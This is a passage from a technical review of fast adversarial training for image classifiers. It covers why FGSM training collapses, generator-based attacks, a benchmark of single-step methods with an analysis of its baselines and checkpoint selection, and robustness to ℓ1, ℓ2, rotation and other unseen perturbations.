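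A control experiment supports this account. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues removed from the original images everything that overlapped with the patterns, so that a simple linear classifier could use the patterns robustly. Training then did not collapse at any tested combination of budget and pattern strength, and curvature stayed low. When the overlap was present, curvature rose early in both FGSM and PGD training. It levelled off under PGD but kept rising under FGSM, reaching 100 times the PGD level. Combining the two kinds of features apparently requires a more curved network, and enough curvature makes FGSM ineffective. The network can then stop using the harder features without raising its training loss.

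This is the strongest causal evidence among the four explanations, but it comes from artificial patterns. The evidence for natural images is mixed. Removing fine detail from CIFAR-10 images prevented the collapse at 8/255, raising accuracy under PGD from 0.0% to 47.0%, but accuracy remained at 0.0% at 16/255. Natural images may contain several kinds of features that can cause a collapse.

#### A hidden response to the perturbation

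A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a network learns during training and shows when a particular pattern, the trigger, is present. Zhao and colleagues argue that a collapsed network has something similar, with one part that processes the image and another that responds to the FGSM perturbation. In their view, perturbations for images of the same class share a weak trigger that helps the network identify the class.

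They tested this mostly at 16/255. Penalizing perturbations that resemble their class average prevented collapse on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but the penalty could also help by keeping the perturbations varied. It's unclear how the penalty works, because it is written in terms of gradient signs, which are flat almost everywhere and so normally give no learning signal. Their measurements fit the theory poorly, because a shared trigger should make perturbations within a class more alike, but these perturbations were less alike in FGSM training than in PGD training.

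Their other intervention penalises weights that are unusually large for their layer, which they suspect form the hidden pathway. It kept all three runs robust, whereas an ordinary penalty on all weights did not. This suggests that outlying weights play some part. But when Pan restored the pre-collapse values of the 20% of weight tensors that had changed most, accuracy under PGD-10 rose only from 4.3% to 13.3%. It had been 40.9% before the collapse. The small recovery suggests that the damage is spread through much of the network. It doesn't refute the theory, because the changed tensors needn't be those with the most outliers, and the budgets differed.

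One epoch of training on clean images also restored some collapsed networks enough for adversarial training to continue, but they tended to collapse again. This shows that collapse can be reversed, which is consistent with most of the other explanations too.

### Would a generator fail in the same way?

None of the generator studies followed a collapse batch by batch, so this comparison with FGSM is an inference from how the attackers work. Some conditions for collapse don't depend on the attacker, since images contain the same easy but fragile features whether FGSM or a generator perturbs them. The training loss also doesn't include harmful perturbations that the attacker misses, so with a generator, the weights could move from robust to vulnerable while the loss stays similarly flat.

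The generator's input probably matters most. FGSM can become useless within 75 batches because every change to the classifier immediately changes the attack. A generator that receives only the gradient at the clean image has the same weakness. A generator that receives only the image shouldn't fail this way, though it can still fall behind as the classifier changes.

Unlike FGSM, a generator can learn new perturbations when the old ones stop working, but it needs useful gradients from the classifier, and a collapse may remove them. When Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues induced a collapse on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, PGD often failed to find adversarial examples that AutoAttack found. A generator that learns from the same gradients would probably have trouble finding them too.

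The design of the output also affects the risk. Most generators are smooth functions of their input, so a tiny gradient value shouldn't flip a pixel's change from one extreme to the other. FGSM-SDI is an exception because it receives gradient signs and ends with an FGSM step. The training loss for Lee and colleagues' generator penalizes large perturbations, so the generator could fail as DeepFool did, by shrinking its perturbations once they stop fooling the classifier. Training doesn't push a generator to shrink its perturbations in this way if it limits its output with tanh and has no such penalty.

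Wang and Yu trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with a generator that receives only the label, and the classifier kept some robustness to PGD-10. This is evidence that shared class patterns are not enough to cause a collapse, since such a generator should be especially risky if they were. However, different budgets and training schedules may also explain why this classifier did not collapse.

Among methods that use a generator, the image-only version of FGSM-SDI shows the clearest collapse, but training with a random start collapsed too, so the cause may be the final FGSM step rather than the generator. Jiang and colleagues' image-only training had no such step but also produced a classifier without robustness. They report only its final accuracy, so it may have lost its robustness suddenly or never had any. Measuring accuracy against both PGD and the generator every 100 batches would show which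 happened.

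## Single-step methods compared under one protocol

Most fast adversarial training methods keep FGSM's single gradient step and change other parts of the training procedure so that the classifier stays robust. They use no generator, so a method that adds one has to outperform them, as well as PGD training, to justify the extra network.

### Four changes to FGSM training

*Make Some Noise* gives a general form that covers most single-step attacks:

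$$\delta=\psi\Big(\eta+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\nabla_x L(\theta,\,x+\eta,\,y)\Big)$$

The noise η moves the image to a new starting point, and α is the step size. The function ψ either projects the perturbation back into the budget or leaves it unchanged. Plain FGSM uses no noise and a step size of ε.

**Random-start FGSM** draws each entry of η uniformly between −ε and ε, takes a step of 1.25ε and projects the result back into the budget. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, calculated the root-mean-square length of this perturbation for an image with d pixel values:

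$$\sqrt{d}\;\sqrt{-\frac{\alpha^3}{6\varepsilon}+\frac{\alpha^2}{2}+\frac{\varepsilon^2}{3}}$$

With a random start and α = 1.25ε, the perturbation is 0.89 times as long as a full FGSM step. At a budget of 8/255, that is equivalent to a plain step of about 7/255. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tried this shorter step without noise and stopped training before a collapse. Accuracy under PGD-50 was 45.35%, compared with 45.60% for the random start. On CIFAR-10, the random start prevented collapse up to a budget of 9/255, but accuracy under attack was 0% at 10/255.

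**N-FGSM** widens the noise to between −2ε and 2ε, takes a step of ε and leaves out the projection, which can cancel the gradient step. For example, if the budget is 8/255, the noise on one pixel value is 12/255 and the gradient is positive, the total change without projection is 20/255. Projection would cut this to 8/255, the same value it would give for the noise alone. Projection thus makes the perturbation more like random noise, and *Make Some Noise* reports that projection lowers robustness.

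N-FGSM trains on perturbations larger than those the model must withstand. If the noise is independent of the gradient's sign, the root-mean-square change to a pixel value is √(4/3 + 1) ε, or about 1.5ε. Larger steps require more noise. With noise of up to ε, accuracy under PGD-50 was 49.68% for a step of 1.25ε but 0% for 1.5ε.

**GradAlign** keeps the plain FGSM step and adds a penalty to the classifier's loss:

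$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\eta}\Big[1-\cos\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y),\;\nabla_x L(\theta,x+\eta,y)\big)\Big]$$

The penalty compares the gradient at the clean image with the gradient at a random point within the budget. If the two gradients are (3, 4) and (4, 3), their cosine is 0.96 and the penalty is (1 − 0.96)λ = 0.04λ. If they are (3, 4) and (−4, 3), they are perpendicular and the penalty is λ. A low penalty means FGSM's assumption of a linear loss roughly holds.

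Lowering the penalty requires differentiating a gradient. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that this made training about three times as slow as FGSM, but they saw no collapse at budgets up to 32/255. The weight λ needs tuning, however, and *Make Some Noise* reports no competitive setting for a wide network on SVHN at budgets of 6/255 or more.

**NuAT** penalises changes in the classifier's logits across a whole batch. Sriramanan, Addepalli and colleagues, in *Towards Efficient and Effective Adversarial Training* (2021), use the training loss

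$$L_{\text{CE}}(X,Y)+\lambda\,\big\|Z(\tilde X)-Z(X)\big\|_*$$

L_CE is the cross-entropy on the clean images X with labels Y. Z(X) is a matrix of logits with one row per image and one column per class, and X̃ contains the attacked images. The nuclear norm ‖·‖* is the sum of a matrix's singular values. It depends on how large the changes are and on how many independent directions they take. Two possible changes for two images and two classes show the difference:

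$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix}\qquad\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Both images move towards the first class in the left matrix and towards different classes in the right one. The square root of the summed squares is 1.41 for both matrices, but the nuclear norm is 1.41 for the left and 2 for the right. NuAT therefore penalises changes that differ between images more than changes they share.

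NuAT's attack takes a single step from a small random start. The step raises the cross-entropy plus the nuclear norm in every other batch, and only the cross-entropy in the rest. On an 18-layer ResNet, Sriramanan and colleagues measured 49.24% accuracy under AutoAttack for NuAT and 48.75% for PGD-10 training. They acknowledged that the single-step version was less stable than a two-step one on large networks and long training schedules.

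### How much time a single step saves

Random-start FGSM and N-FGSM need two forward-backward pairs per batch, as plain FGSM does. Seven-step PGD needs eight, so by this count it should take 4 times as long. On CIFAR-10, Wong and colleagues measured 104.9 seconds per epoch for seven-step PGD and 25.4 seconds for random-start FGSM, a ratio of 4.1.

PGD training needed fewer epochs, though, reaching 45% accuracy under attack in 10 epochs, compared with 15 for FGSM training. Reaching that accuracy took 17.5 minutes with PGD and 6.3 minutes with FGSM, so FGSM training was only 2.8 times as fast.

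The original PGD training code took 4,966 minutes (about 83 hours) on the same hardware. Most of the drop from 80 hours to 6 minutes therefore came from a different network, a faster learning-rate schedule and lower-precision arithmetic, rather than from FGSM. These three changes speed up PGD training too.

### The benchmark

*FastAT Benchmark* (Chao Pan and Xin Yao, April 2026) reimplements 21 methods in one codebase, including two versions of PGD training. Pan and Yao used an 18-layer ResNet for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and a variant, PreActResNet-18, for Tiny ImageNet. They trained each method three times for 100 epochs, with no extra data. The protocol also prescribes heavily softened labels and a running average of the weights.

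The table gives percentage accuracy under AutoAttack, with the standard deviation over three runs, and training time in seconds. Training times on CIFAR-100 were close to those on CIFAR-10. For comparison, the table includes two of the best fast methods: FGSM-PGI, which starts from perturbations found earlier in training, and LIET, which removes label information during training.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | Time, CIFAR-10 | Time, Tiny ImageNet |
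|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | 37.28 ± 0.30 | 16.62 ± 0.54 | 14.87 ± 3.77 | 1,996 | 8,109 |
| Random-start FGSM | 43.09 ± 5.33 | 21.42 ± 2.24 | 16.33 ± 0.67 | 1,902 | 8,129 |
| N-FGSM | 47.77 ± 0.41 | 24.86 ± 0.46 | 18.79 ± 0.08 | 1,941 | 8,163 |
| GradAlign | 47.99 ± 0.62 | 25.37 ± 0.14 | 17.87 ± 0.19 | 5,612 | 35,944 |
| NuAT | 50.10 ± 0.18 | 14.41 ± 3.29 | 10.20 ± 0.44 | 2,937 | 15,309 |
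| FGSM-PGI | 49.89 ± 0.08 | 26.29 ± 0.16 | 19.55 ± 0.11 | 2,647 | 11,200 |
| LIET | 49.99 ± 0.15 | 26.64 ± 0.13 | 19.88 ± 0.09 | 2,605 | 11,463 |
| PGD | 44.33 ± 0.08 | 21.44 ± 0.23 | 17.04 ± 0.08 | 6,954 | 28,575 |
| PGD with weight averaging | 50.49 ± 0.15 | 26.90 ± 0.17 | 19.77 ± 0.16 | 7,027 | 28,573 |

Of the four remedies, N-FGSM has the best trade-off between robustness and training time. It is four to ten points more robust than plain FGSM and takes about as long to train. GradAlign is about as robust as N-FGSM, but it took nearly three times as long on CIFAR-10 and longer than PGD training on Tiny ImageNet.

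NuAT has the highest AutoAttack score of any fast method on CIFAR-10 but the lowest of all methods on the other two datasets. The penalty weight λ may explain the low scores. With ten classes, the matrix of logit changes has at most ten singular values, but with a hundred classes it can have a hundred. For changes of the same overall size, this makes the largest possible nuclear norm about three times as high, so a λ that works on CIFAR-10 may be too large for CIFAR-100. NuAT's clean accuracy on Tiny ImageNet was also the lowest, at 26.63%, which fits this explanation. More classes alone don't rule the method out, since Sriramanan and colleagues got 31.96% under AutoAttack on 100 ImageNet classes, within about a point of PGD training.

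In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) argue that a fast method should work on new datasets and networks with the same settings, because searching for new ones uses up the time saved. Their method varies the step size at random and adjusts the maximum step size to the curvature of the loss. They report that one group of settings prevented collapse in all their tests, but the benchmark does not include SORA.

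LIET and FGSM-PGI did well on all three datasets. LIET came within about half a point of PGD with weight averaging and took 33% to 40% as long. Pan and Yao helped create LIET and three other methods in the comparison, so a rerun by another group would be useful.

### Two baselines, two conclusions

The paper concludes that well-designed single-step methods can match or surpass PGD training. This is clearly true when the comparison is with plain PGD training. On CIFAR-10, 15 of the 19 other methods scored higher than it under AutoAttack, though one did so by only 0.01 points. No method beat PGD training with weight averaging on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. On Tiny ImageNet, LIET beat it by 0.11 points, which is less than the variation between runs.

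PGD with weight averaging is a fairer baseline than plain PGD. According to the protocol, every method uses averaging, but the results list PGD with and without it. Plain PGD needed 0.09 GB less memory than averaged PGD, plain FGSM and N-FGSM on both CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, which suggests that it was the only method trained without averaging. Extra copies of the weights would explain why the difference is the same for both image sizes.

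Plain PGD also did unusually badly. Its 44.33% on CIFAR-10 is more than four points below what Sriramanan and colleagues measured for PGD-10 training on an 18-layer ResNet. In their tests, weight averaging added 0.3 to 1.5 points to three other methods, but in the benchmark it seems to add six to PGD. Plain PGD may have suffered from ordinary overfitting late in the 100-epoch run, which averaging can reduce. A fast method that beats this baseline may therefore still be less robust than well-tuned PGD training.

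### What checkpoint selection hides

The benchmark holds out 1,000 images from training for CIFAR and 2,000 for Tiny ImageNet, then reports results for the checkpoint with the highest PGD-10 accuracy on them. If a network collapses in epoch 40, the table shows the result from an earlier checkpoint instead of the collapse.

In the benchmark, plain FGSM reaches 37.28% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, with hardly any variation between runs, while Sriramanan and colleagues report 0.00% with a similar network. The benchmark's figure is close to what Wong and colleagues got by stopping FGSM training early, and so is its clean accuracy (69.17%, compared with their 71.14%). The benchmark result is therefore for FGSM combined with early stopping and weight averaging. However, the training time appears to cover the full run, including the epochs after the best checkpoint.

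Choosing a checkpoint this way is reasonable in practice because running PGD-10 on 1,000 images takes roughly a tenth of the computation of one FGSM epoch. But also reporting the last checkpoint would separate methods that stay robust from those that depend on checkpoint selection. The large spread of random-start FGSM, 5.33 points, hints that its runs reached their best checkpoints at different stages of training.

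Teymourian and colleagues propose a warning sign that takes less computation to check. During single-step training, they compare the gradient at the random starting point with the gradient at the perturbed image, and training already does nearly all of the computation this requires. In one FGSM run on CIFAR-10, the cosine between the two gradients began to fall about 50 batches before accuracy under FGSM visibly diverged from accuracy under PGD.

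#### A collapse that PGD-10 missed

Selecting a network by its accuracy under PGD-10 fails if the network masks its gradients. This seems to have happened with ELLE, a method that penalises local curvature of the loss. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy was 50.74 ± 3.46% under PGD-10 but 32.46 ± 25.27% under AutoAttack.

An average of 32% suggests a mediocre method, but probably none of the three networks scored near 32%. If two runs did equally well and the spread is the usual sample standard deviation, those two scored about 47% and the third about 3%. The same calculation for the other attacks, assuming that the same run did worst, gives this picture:

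| Attack | Two good runs | Bad run |
|---|---|---|
| PGD-10 | 53% | 47% |
| PGD-50 | 52% | 37% |
| AutoAttack | 47% | 3% |

These single-run results are reconstructed from the averages and spreads, not published. They are consistent with a network that had lost almost all its robustness but whose misleading gradients weakened PGD. PGD with ten steps would have missed nearly all of this loss, and with fifty steps it would have detected only part of it. ELLE showed no such split on CIFAR-100 or Tiny ImageNet.

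### The gap between PGD and AutoAttack

The next table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 and, for all three datasets, PGD-50 accuracy minus AutoAttack accuracy, in points. SSAT is another single-step method.

| Training | PGD-50, CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack, CIFAR-10 | Gap, CIFAR-10 | Gap, CIFAR-100 | Gap, Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-FGSM | 53.07 | 47.77 | 5.3 | 5.5 | 6.4 |
| GradAlign | 52.87 | 47.99 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 6.5 |
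| NuAT | 54.63 | 50.10 | 4.5 | 7.2 | 4.9 |
| LIET | 55.97 | 49.99 | 6.0 | 5.8 | 6.6 |
| SSAT | 51.46 | 38.33 | 13.1 | 4.3 | 5.6 |
| ELLE | 47.19 | 32.46 | 14.7 | 5.1 | 6.1 |
| PGD | 46.31 | 44.33 | 2.0 | 4.4 | 5.7 |
| PGD with weight averaging | 54.17 | 50.49 | 3.7 | 5.0 | 6.4 |

On CIFAR-10, most single-step methods lose between 4.5 and 6.3 points when AutoAttack replaces PGD-50, while the two PGD-trained networks lose 2.0 and 3.7. Seven fast methods score higher than averaged PGD under PGD-50, with LIET ahead by 1.8 points, but because of these larger losses all seven score lower than averaged PGD under AutoAttack.

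A gap of five points isn't by itself a sign of gradient masking, since averaged PGD and N-FGSM both have a 6.4-point gap on Tiny ImageNet. SSAT's 13-point gap on CIFAR-10 does suggest masking, and all three networks must have had it, because SSAT's AutoAttack score varied by only 1.55 points between runs. ELLE's average, by contrast, probably reflects a single bad run.

FGSM-SDI, which learns its starting point, had a gap of 3.7 points on a CIFAR-10 ResNet in the paper that introduced it, close to the 3.9 points for PGD-10 training. This suggests that FGSM-SDI causes no unusual masking, but those networks were trained on a different schedule.

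### The missing generator

None of the 21 methods trains a generator network, and neither does any of the 15 listed on the *FastAT Benchmark* project page. The most similar methods reuse perturbations directly. FGSM-PGI draws on past perturbations, and three others start from universal perturbations, each of which works on many images. Like a generator, these methods carry information from one batch to the next, but they don't need a second network. Reusing perturbations can take a lot of memory: FGSM-PGI used 18.57 GB on Tiny ImageNet, four times as much as N-FGSM.

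FGSM-SDI, from Jia and colleagues, is the natural candidate to fill the gap because its code is public and its AutoAttack result still needs independent testing. A useful comparison would run it under the benchmark's protocol alongside four controls.

| Control | What it would measure |
|---|---|
| FGSM-SDI with only the image as the generator's input | The benefit of giving the generator the current gradient |
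| Two-step PGD with tuned step sizes | The benefit of the generator at the same number of gradients per attack |
| LIET and FGSM-PGI | Whether the generator beats good methods of similar speed |
| PGD-10 with weight averaging | How much robustness the shortcut loses |

FGSM-SDI should take about 3,000 seconds on CIFAR-10, judging by its number of forward-backward pairs. LIET, FGSM-PGI and NuAT reach about 50% accuracy under AutoAttack in less time. FGSM-SDI's generator would be worth using only if it did clearly better than that, or did equally well on datasets where some of the others fail.

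Three runs per method are too few to detect occasional collapses. If a method collapses in one run out of five, the chance of seeing no collapse is 51% with three runs and 11% with ten. Researchers should report every run separately, with results for both its best and its last checkpoint. They should choose the best checkpoint using an attack that doesn't rely only on cross-entropy gradients, such as AutoAttack on a few hundred validation images.

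Weight averaging makes it harder to test whether a classifier resists only the generator it trained with. The generator trains against the current weights, but the final classifier uses the averaged ones. The classifier could therefore be accurate against that generator only because the generator was fitted to a slightly different network. Any new generator used as a test would have to train against the averaged classifier.

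## Robustness to kinds of attack not used in training

Most of the tests so far kept the attacker inside the perturbation budget used in training. A classifier fails such a test when the attack searches the allowed changes better than the training attack did. An attacker can also make a different kind of change, such as altering a few pixels a great deal or rotating the picture. Even a perfect inner maximisation guarantees nothing about changes outside the allowed set S. PGD-trained classifiers have this weakness too, so a generator would have an advantage only if training on its perturbations made the classifier robust to more kinds of change than training on PGD's does.

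### Training on one budget, testing on another

In *Learning to Generate Noise for Multi-Attack Robustness*, Madaan, Shin and Hwang (2020) trained the same wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 with PGD under three budgets. With pixel values running from 0 to 1, the ℓ∞ budget was the usual 8/255. The ℓ2 budget limited the Euclidean length of the perturbation to 128/255, or about 0.5. The ℓ1 budget limited the sum of the absolute changes to 2000/255, or about 7.8, enough to turn seven pixel values from black to white.

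Each budget allows changes that the others forbid. Changing all 3,072 pixel values by 8/255 stays within the ℓ∞ budget, but the perturbation's Euclidean length is 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget, and the absolute changes sum to 96, twelve times the ℓ1 budget. The ℓ2 budget, however, lets a single pixel value change by 128/255, sixteen times the ℓ∞ limit.

The table gives accuracy in per cent under the strongest of several attacks for each budget. In the last column, the attacker may choose any of the three budgets for each image.

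| Training | Clean | ℓ∞ attacks | ℓ2 attacks | ℓ1 attacks | Any of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.7 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| PGD, ℓ∞ | 86.8 | 44.9 | 55.0 | 26.2 | 25.6 |
| PGD, ℓ2 | 89.4 | 28.8 | 65.8 | 54.2 | 28.6 |
| PGD, ℓ1 | 93.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 80.7 | 0.0 |

Some robustness carries over between the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 budgets, but an attacker who can choose the budget still cuts the ℓ∞-trained network's accuracy from 44.9% to 25.6%.

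The ℓ1-trained network probably has both kinds of weakness. Its accuracy under ℓ1 PGD was 93.9%, no lower than on clean images, but an attack that scatters black and white pixels reduced it to 80.7%. So the gradient attack had stopped working, and 80.7% may be well above the network's true ℓ1 robustness. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, had more success with ℓ1 training, and their network kept 66.2% accuracy under ℓ1 attacks and 53.4% under ℓ∞ attacks of 4/255. Their training attack changes only the pixel values with the largest gradients. The network overfitted to the attack when it always changed the same fraction of values, so Tramèr and Boneh drew the fraction at random each time. Varying the attack did help in this case, but against other attacks within the same budget.

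### Why resisting one change can mean giving in to another

Tramèr and Boneh also proved that on some classification tasks, a model must give up robustness to one family of attacks to gain robustness to another. In their example, the label is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature usually equals the label. Many weak features each correlate very slightly with it, and together they also predict it well. A small ℓ∞ perturbation can shift every weak feature towards the other class but barely affects the strong one, whereas an ℓ1 perturbation can reverse the strong feature but is too small to shift all the weak ones.

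Take a positive example whose weak features an ℓ∞ attack has reversed, and a negative example whose strong feature an ℓ1 attack has reversed. Both now have a positive strong feature and negative weak ones, so no classifier can tell them apart. Let a be the probability that a classifier answers +1 to this combination, and b the probability that it answers +1 to the opposite one. Its accuracies under the two attacks are

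$$A_\infty=\tfrac{1}{2}(1+a-b),\qquad A_1=\tfrac{1}{2}(1+b-a)$$

They add up to 1, so their average is 50%, no better than guessing. Training against a stronger attacker, learned or not, can't change this average.

The conflict is much milder for real photographs. On CIFAR-10, Tramèr and Boneh trained a network on either an ℓ∞ or an ℓ1 perturbation of each image, whichever raised the loss more. The network kept 61.1% accuracy when the attacker could use either type. The best networks trained against a single type scored 71.0% against ℓ∞ and 66.2% against ℓ1, so a network without any trade-off could have reached 66.2% against an attacker free to use either.

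On MNIST, the same approach with three budgets reached only 52.4%, partly because of gradient masking. The ℓ∞-trained MNIST network had learned to ignore pixel values below 0.3, the size of its budget. Most MNIST pixels are black, so the gradient doesn't show an ℓ1 or ℓ2 attacker that a larger change would have an effect. The network kept 78.1% accuracy under ℓ2 PGD but only 14.0% under a gradient-free attack. Networks trained on all three budgets learned similar thresholds. PGD can therefore overestimate robustness to a kind of attack not used in training, even when it works well for the kind that was used.

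### Rotations, fog and snow

Robustness carries over even less to changes that move or cover parts of an image. Tramèr and Boneh rotated CIFAR-10 images by up to 30 degrees and shifted them by up to three pixels, trying every small combination of the two. An undefended network kept 5.9% accuracy, and the ℓ∞-trained network kept about 9%, judging by its published average over the two kinds of attack. A network trained on rotations and shifts had no robustness to ℓ∞ attacks.

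Training on both rotations and ℓ∞ perturbations brought accuracy to 65.7% when the attacker had to pick one of the two for each image. Accuracy fell to 56.0% when the attacker could combine a smaller rotation with a smaller ℓ∞ perturbation, so a classifier trained on two kinds of attack can still be less robust to a mixture of them.

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, built a benchmark from visible changes that an attacker can optimise. Their fog attack adjusts the settings of an algorithm that draws fog, and their snow attack adjusts the brightness and direction of the flakes. Others warp the image, overlay a striped texture, or alter the frequencies that the JPEG format stores. For an attack A, the score compares a network's accuracy at six distortion sizes with the best accuracy that training directly on A achieved:

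$$\text{UAR}(A)=100\times\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\text{accuracy of the tested network at size }\varepsilon_k}{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\text{accuracy after training on }A\text{ at size }\varepsilon_k}$$

A score of 50 means the network is half as accurate as networks trained for that attack. The last column below averages the scores for the five visible changes and an ℓ1 attack, none of which were used to train these networks. The networks are ResNets trained on 100 ImageNet classes, and budgets are given on a pixel scale from 0 to 255.

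| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | ℓ∞ score | ℓ2 score | Average score, unfamiliar attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7 | 7.3 | 17.2 | 14.0 |
| ℓ∞, budget 4 | 83.9 | 72.1 | 73.6 | 42.3 |
| ℓ∞, budget 16 | 74.5 | 89.1 | 60.0 | 37.5 |
| ℓ2, budget 2,400 | 76.8 | 79.6 | 88.5 | 50.7 |
| ℓ∞, budget 8, and ℓ2, budget 2,400 | 76.5 | 80.0 | 87.3 | 50.8 |

Adversarial training helped against unfamiliar attacks, and ℓ2 training helped most, improving the score on every one except fog. But raising the ℓ∞ budget from 4 to 16 added 17 points to the ℓ∞ score and lowered the average score on unfamiliar attacks by almost five. Lower clean accuracy can't fully explain that drop, because the ℓ2-trained network was only slightly more accurate on clean images and scored 13 points higher on unfamiliar attacks. Adding ℓ∞ attacks to ℓ2 training doubled the computation and gained 0.1 points.

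These results predate the large synthetic training sets that later raised ℓ∞ robustness, so current networks may score differently. Kang and colleagues also aimed each attack at one randomly chosen wrong class, and an attacker who could choose the class would do more damage.

### More variety within one budget

*Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning*, by Dong and colleagues, replaces the single worst perturbation for each image with a probability distribution p over perturbations in the ℓ∞ budget:

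$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{p}\;\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim p}\big[L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\big]+\lambda H(p)\Big]$$

The entropy H(p) is higher when the distribution is more spread out, and λ sets the weight of the entropy term. Without that term, the best distribution would put all its probability on the worst perturbation, because the average loss can't exceed the maximum. The method would then be ordinary adversarial training.

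One version searches separately for each image's distribution, with seven steps and five samples per step. The other two each train a generator. The first generator takes the image and outputs the mean and spread of a distribution, from which training draws one perturbation. The second takes the image and random noise, which allows distributions of almost any shape. The table gives the percentage of images that a classifier labelled correctly under every attack in the study. The perturbation budget was 8/255 for the CIFAR datasets and 4/255 for SVHN.

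| Dataset | PGD training | Separate search | Generator, image | Generator, image and noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 48.26 | 50.56 | 50.04 | 49.81 |
| CIFAR-100 | 24.49 | 27.13 | 26.87 | 26.80 |
| SVHN | 73.38 | 75.55 | 75.00 | 74.13 |

One of the attacks targeted the network's internal features, which exposes the weakness of feature scattering. As an adaptive test, Dong and colleagues also trained new generators against the finished classifiers. The new generators did slightly less damage than 20-step PGD, so the classifiers hadn't merely learned to resist the generators used in their training. Dong and colleagues did not test the classifiers with AutoAttack.

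The CIFAR-10 result is surprising because the published procedure gives the first generator only the image, and when Jiang and colleagues trained a classifier with an image-only generator, it had almost no robustness. Variety in the perturbations may explain part of the difference. In Dong and colleagues' tests, a larger λ generally raised both entropy and robustness, up to a point. But the generator with the most flexible distribution gave the smallest gain on all three datasets, and the gains nearly disappeared against a better baseline. With early stopping and tuned weight decay, PGD training reached 54.20% accuracy under 100-step PGD, and the two generator versions reached 54.58% and 54.43%.

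All these attacks stayed within the ℓ∞ budget. Dong and colleagues state that they don't study other kinds of change, so their results support training on varied perturbations only as a defence against other methods of finding ℓ∞-bounded perturbations.

### One pattern for many images

A generator without variety might produce the same pattern for every image. Such universal perturbations still work against undefended networks. Sun, Sun and Zhao (2025), in *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, tested seven networks and found that a single pattern changed the prediction to the attacker's chosen class 79% of the time on average, and accuracy fell to 13%. In the deeper layers, a few strong features from the pattern outweighed those of the image.

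Their defence fine-tunes the network on perturbations that concentrate a hidden layer's activity in a few neurons. It computes these separately for each image, so it needs no universal patterns. It used at most 5% of the training data and took 19 minutes on average. The attack's success rate fell to 2.8% and accuracy under attack rose to 69%, while accuracy on clean images fell by about two points.

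This suggests that resistance to repeated patterns is fairly easy to acquire, but it is much weaker than robustness to every perturbation in the budget. In the earlier linear example, a single pattern can fool the classifier on only one of the two images, but a separate perturbation for each image fools it on both. A classifier trained against one repeated pattern could do well against new universal patterns and still fail under PGD.

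### Noise that helps the classifier

Madaan and colleagues trained on all three of their budgets and added a generator with an unusual goal. It receives an image and random noise, but it doesn't try to fool the classifier. It learns to produce noise that makes the classifier more robust when added to the training images. Each batch works as follows:

1. PGD computes adversarial examples under one of the three budgets, chosen at random.
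2. A temporary copy of the classifier takes one training step on the generator's noisy images.
3. The generator's weights move in the direction that lowers the temporary copy's loss on the PGD examples.
4. The real classifier trains on the PGD examples, with a penalty if its outputs on the clean, PGD and noisy versions of an image differ.

The method still uses PGD for the inner maximisation, but it attacks each batch under one budget instead of three. As a result, it took 8.4 hours on CIFAR-10, about half the 16 to 17 hours that earlier three-budget methods took.

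An ablation separates the generator from the rest. The figures are accuracies when the attacker may choose any of the three budgets.

| Version | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| PGD with a random budget | 35.0% | 26.2% |
| With the penalty and random noise | 40.6% | 31.1% |
| With the penalty and learned noise | 41.4% | 34.2% |

The penalty produced most of the improvement. Learning the noise added 0.8 points on CIFAR-10 and 3.1 on SVHN. Multi steepest descent, an earlier method that combines all three budgets in every PGD step, scored higher than the full method on CIFAR-10 (42.7%) but took twice as long.

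### Changes left out of training

The three budgets in that ablation were all used in training, but Madaan and colleagues also tested rotations and shifts, which were not. For each image, the "average" method in the table trains on perturbations from all three budgets, and the "strongest" method trains only on the most harmful one. All figures are percentage accuracies.

| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, rotated | SVHN, clean | SVHN, rotated |
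|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 86.0 | 54.2 | 91.6 | 58.7 |
| Strongest | 84.2 | 54.3 | 86.9 | 54.4 |
| Multi steepest descent | 82.7 | 52.5 | 81.8 | 45.9 |
| Learned noise | 81.7 | 52.4 | 92.6 | 65.0 |
| Learned noise, rotations in training | – | 68.9 | – | 83.0 |

On CIFAR-10, learned noise gave no advantage. The first four networks all kept 63% to 65% of their clean accuracy, so the small differences between them mostly reflect how well they classify ordinary images. On SVHN, the network trained with learned noise kept 70% of its clean accuracy and the others 56% to 64%. This lead is real, but the test has no version with random noise, so the cause could be the penalty rather than the generator. Including rotations in training raised accuracy by 16.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 18 on SVHN, far more than any benefit from varied noise.

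Two other tests provide little further evidence. Against image warping on SVHN, learned noise scored 79.6% and the "average" method 77.1%, with standard deviations of 1.7 and 1.1 points. Against one of the JPEG attacks, the "strongest" method scored 87.0%, about the same as its clean accuracy, so the attack was too weak to be informative. Madaan and colleagues also measured errors under non-adversarial corruptions such as blur and fog. Their method had an average error of 16.6%, compared with 22.7% for ℓ∞ PGD training, but for this test their network had also been trained on four other corruptions. The ℓ1-trained network, which had no robustness to ℓ∞ or ℓ2 attacks, had the same average error without that extra training.

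None of these attacks seems to have been adapted to the penalty or the learned noise. A gradient-free search over warps and JPEG changes would be a sensible addition, because gradient attacks made Tramèr and Boneh's MNIST networks look much more robust than they were.

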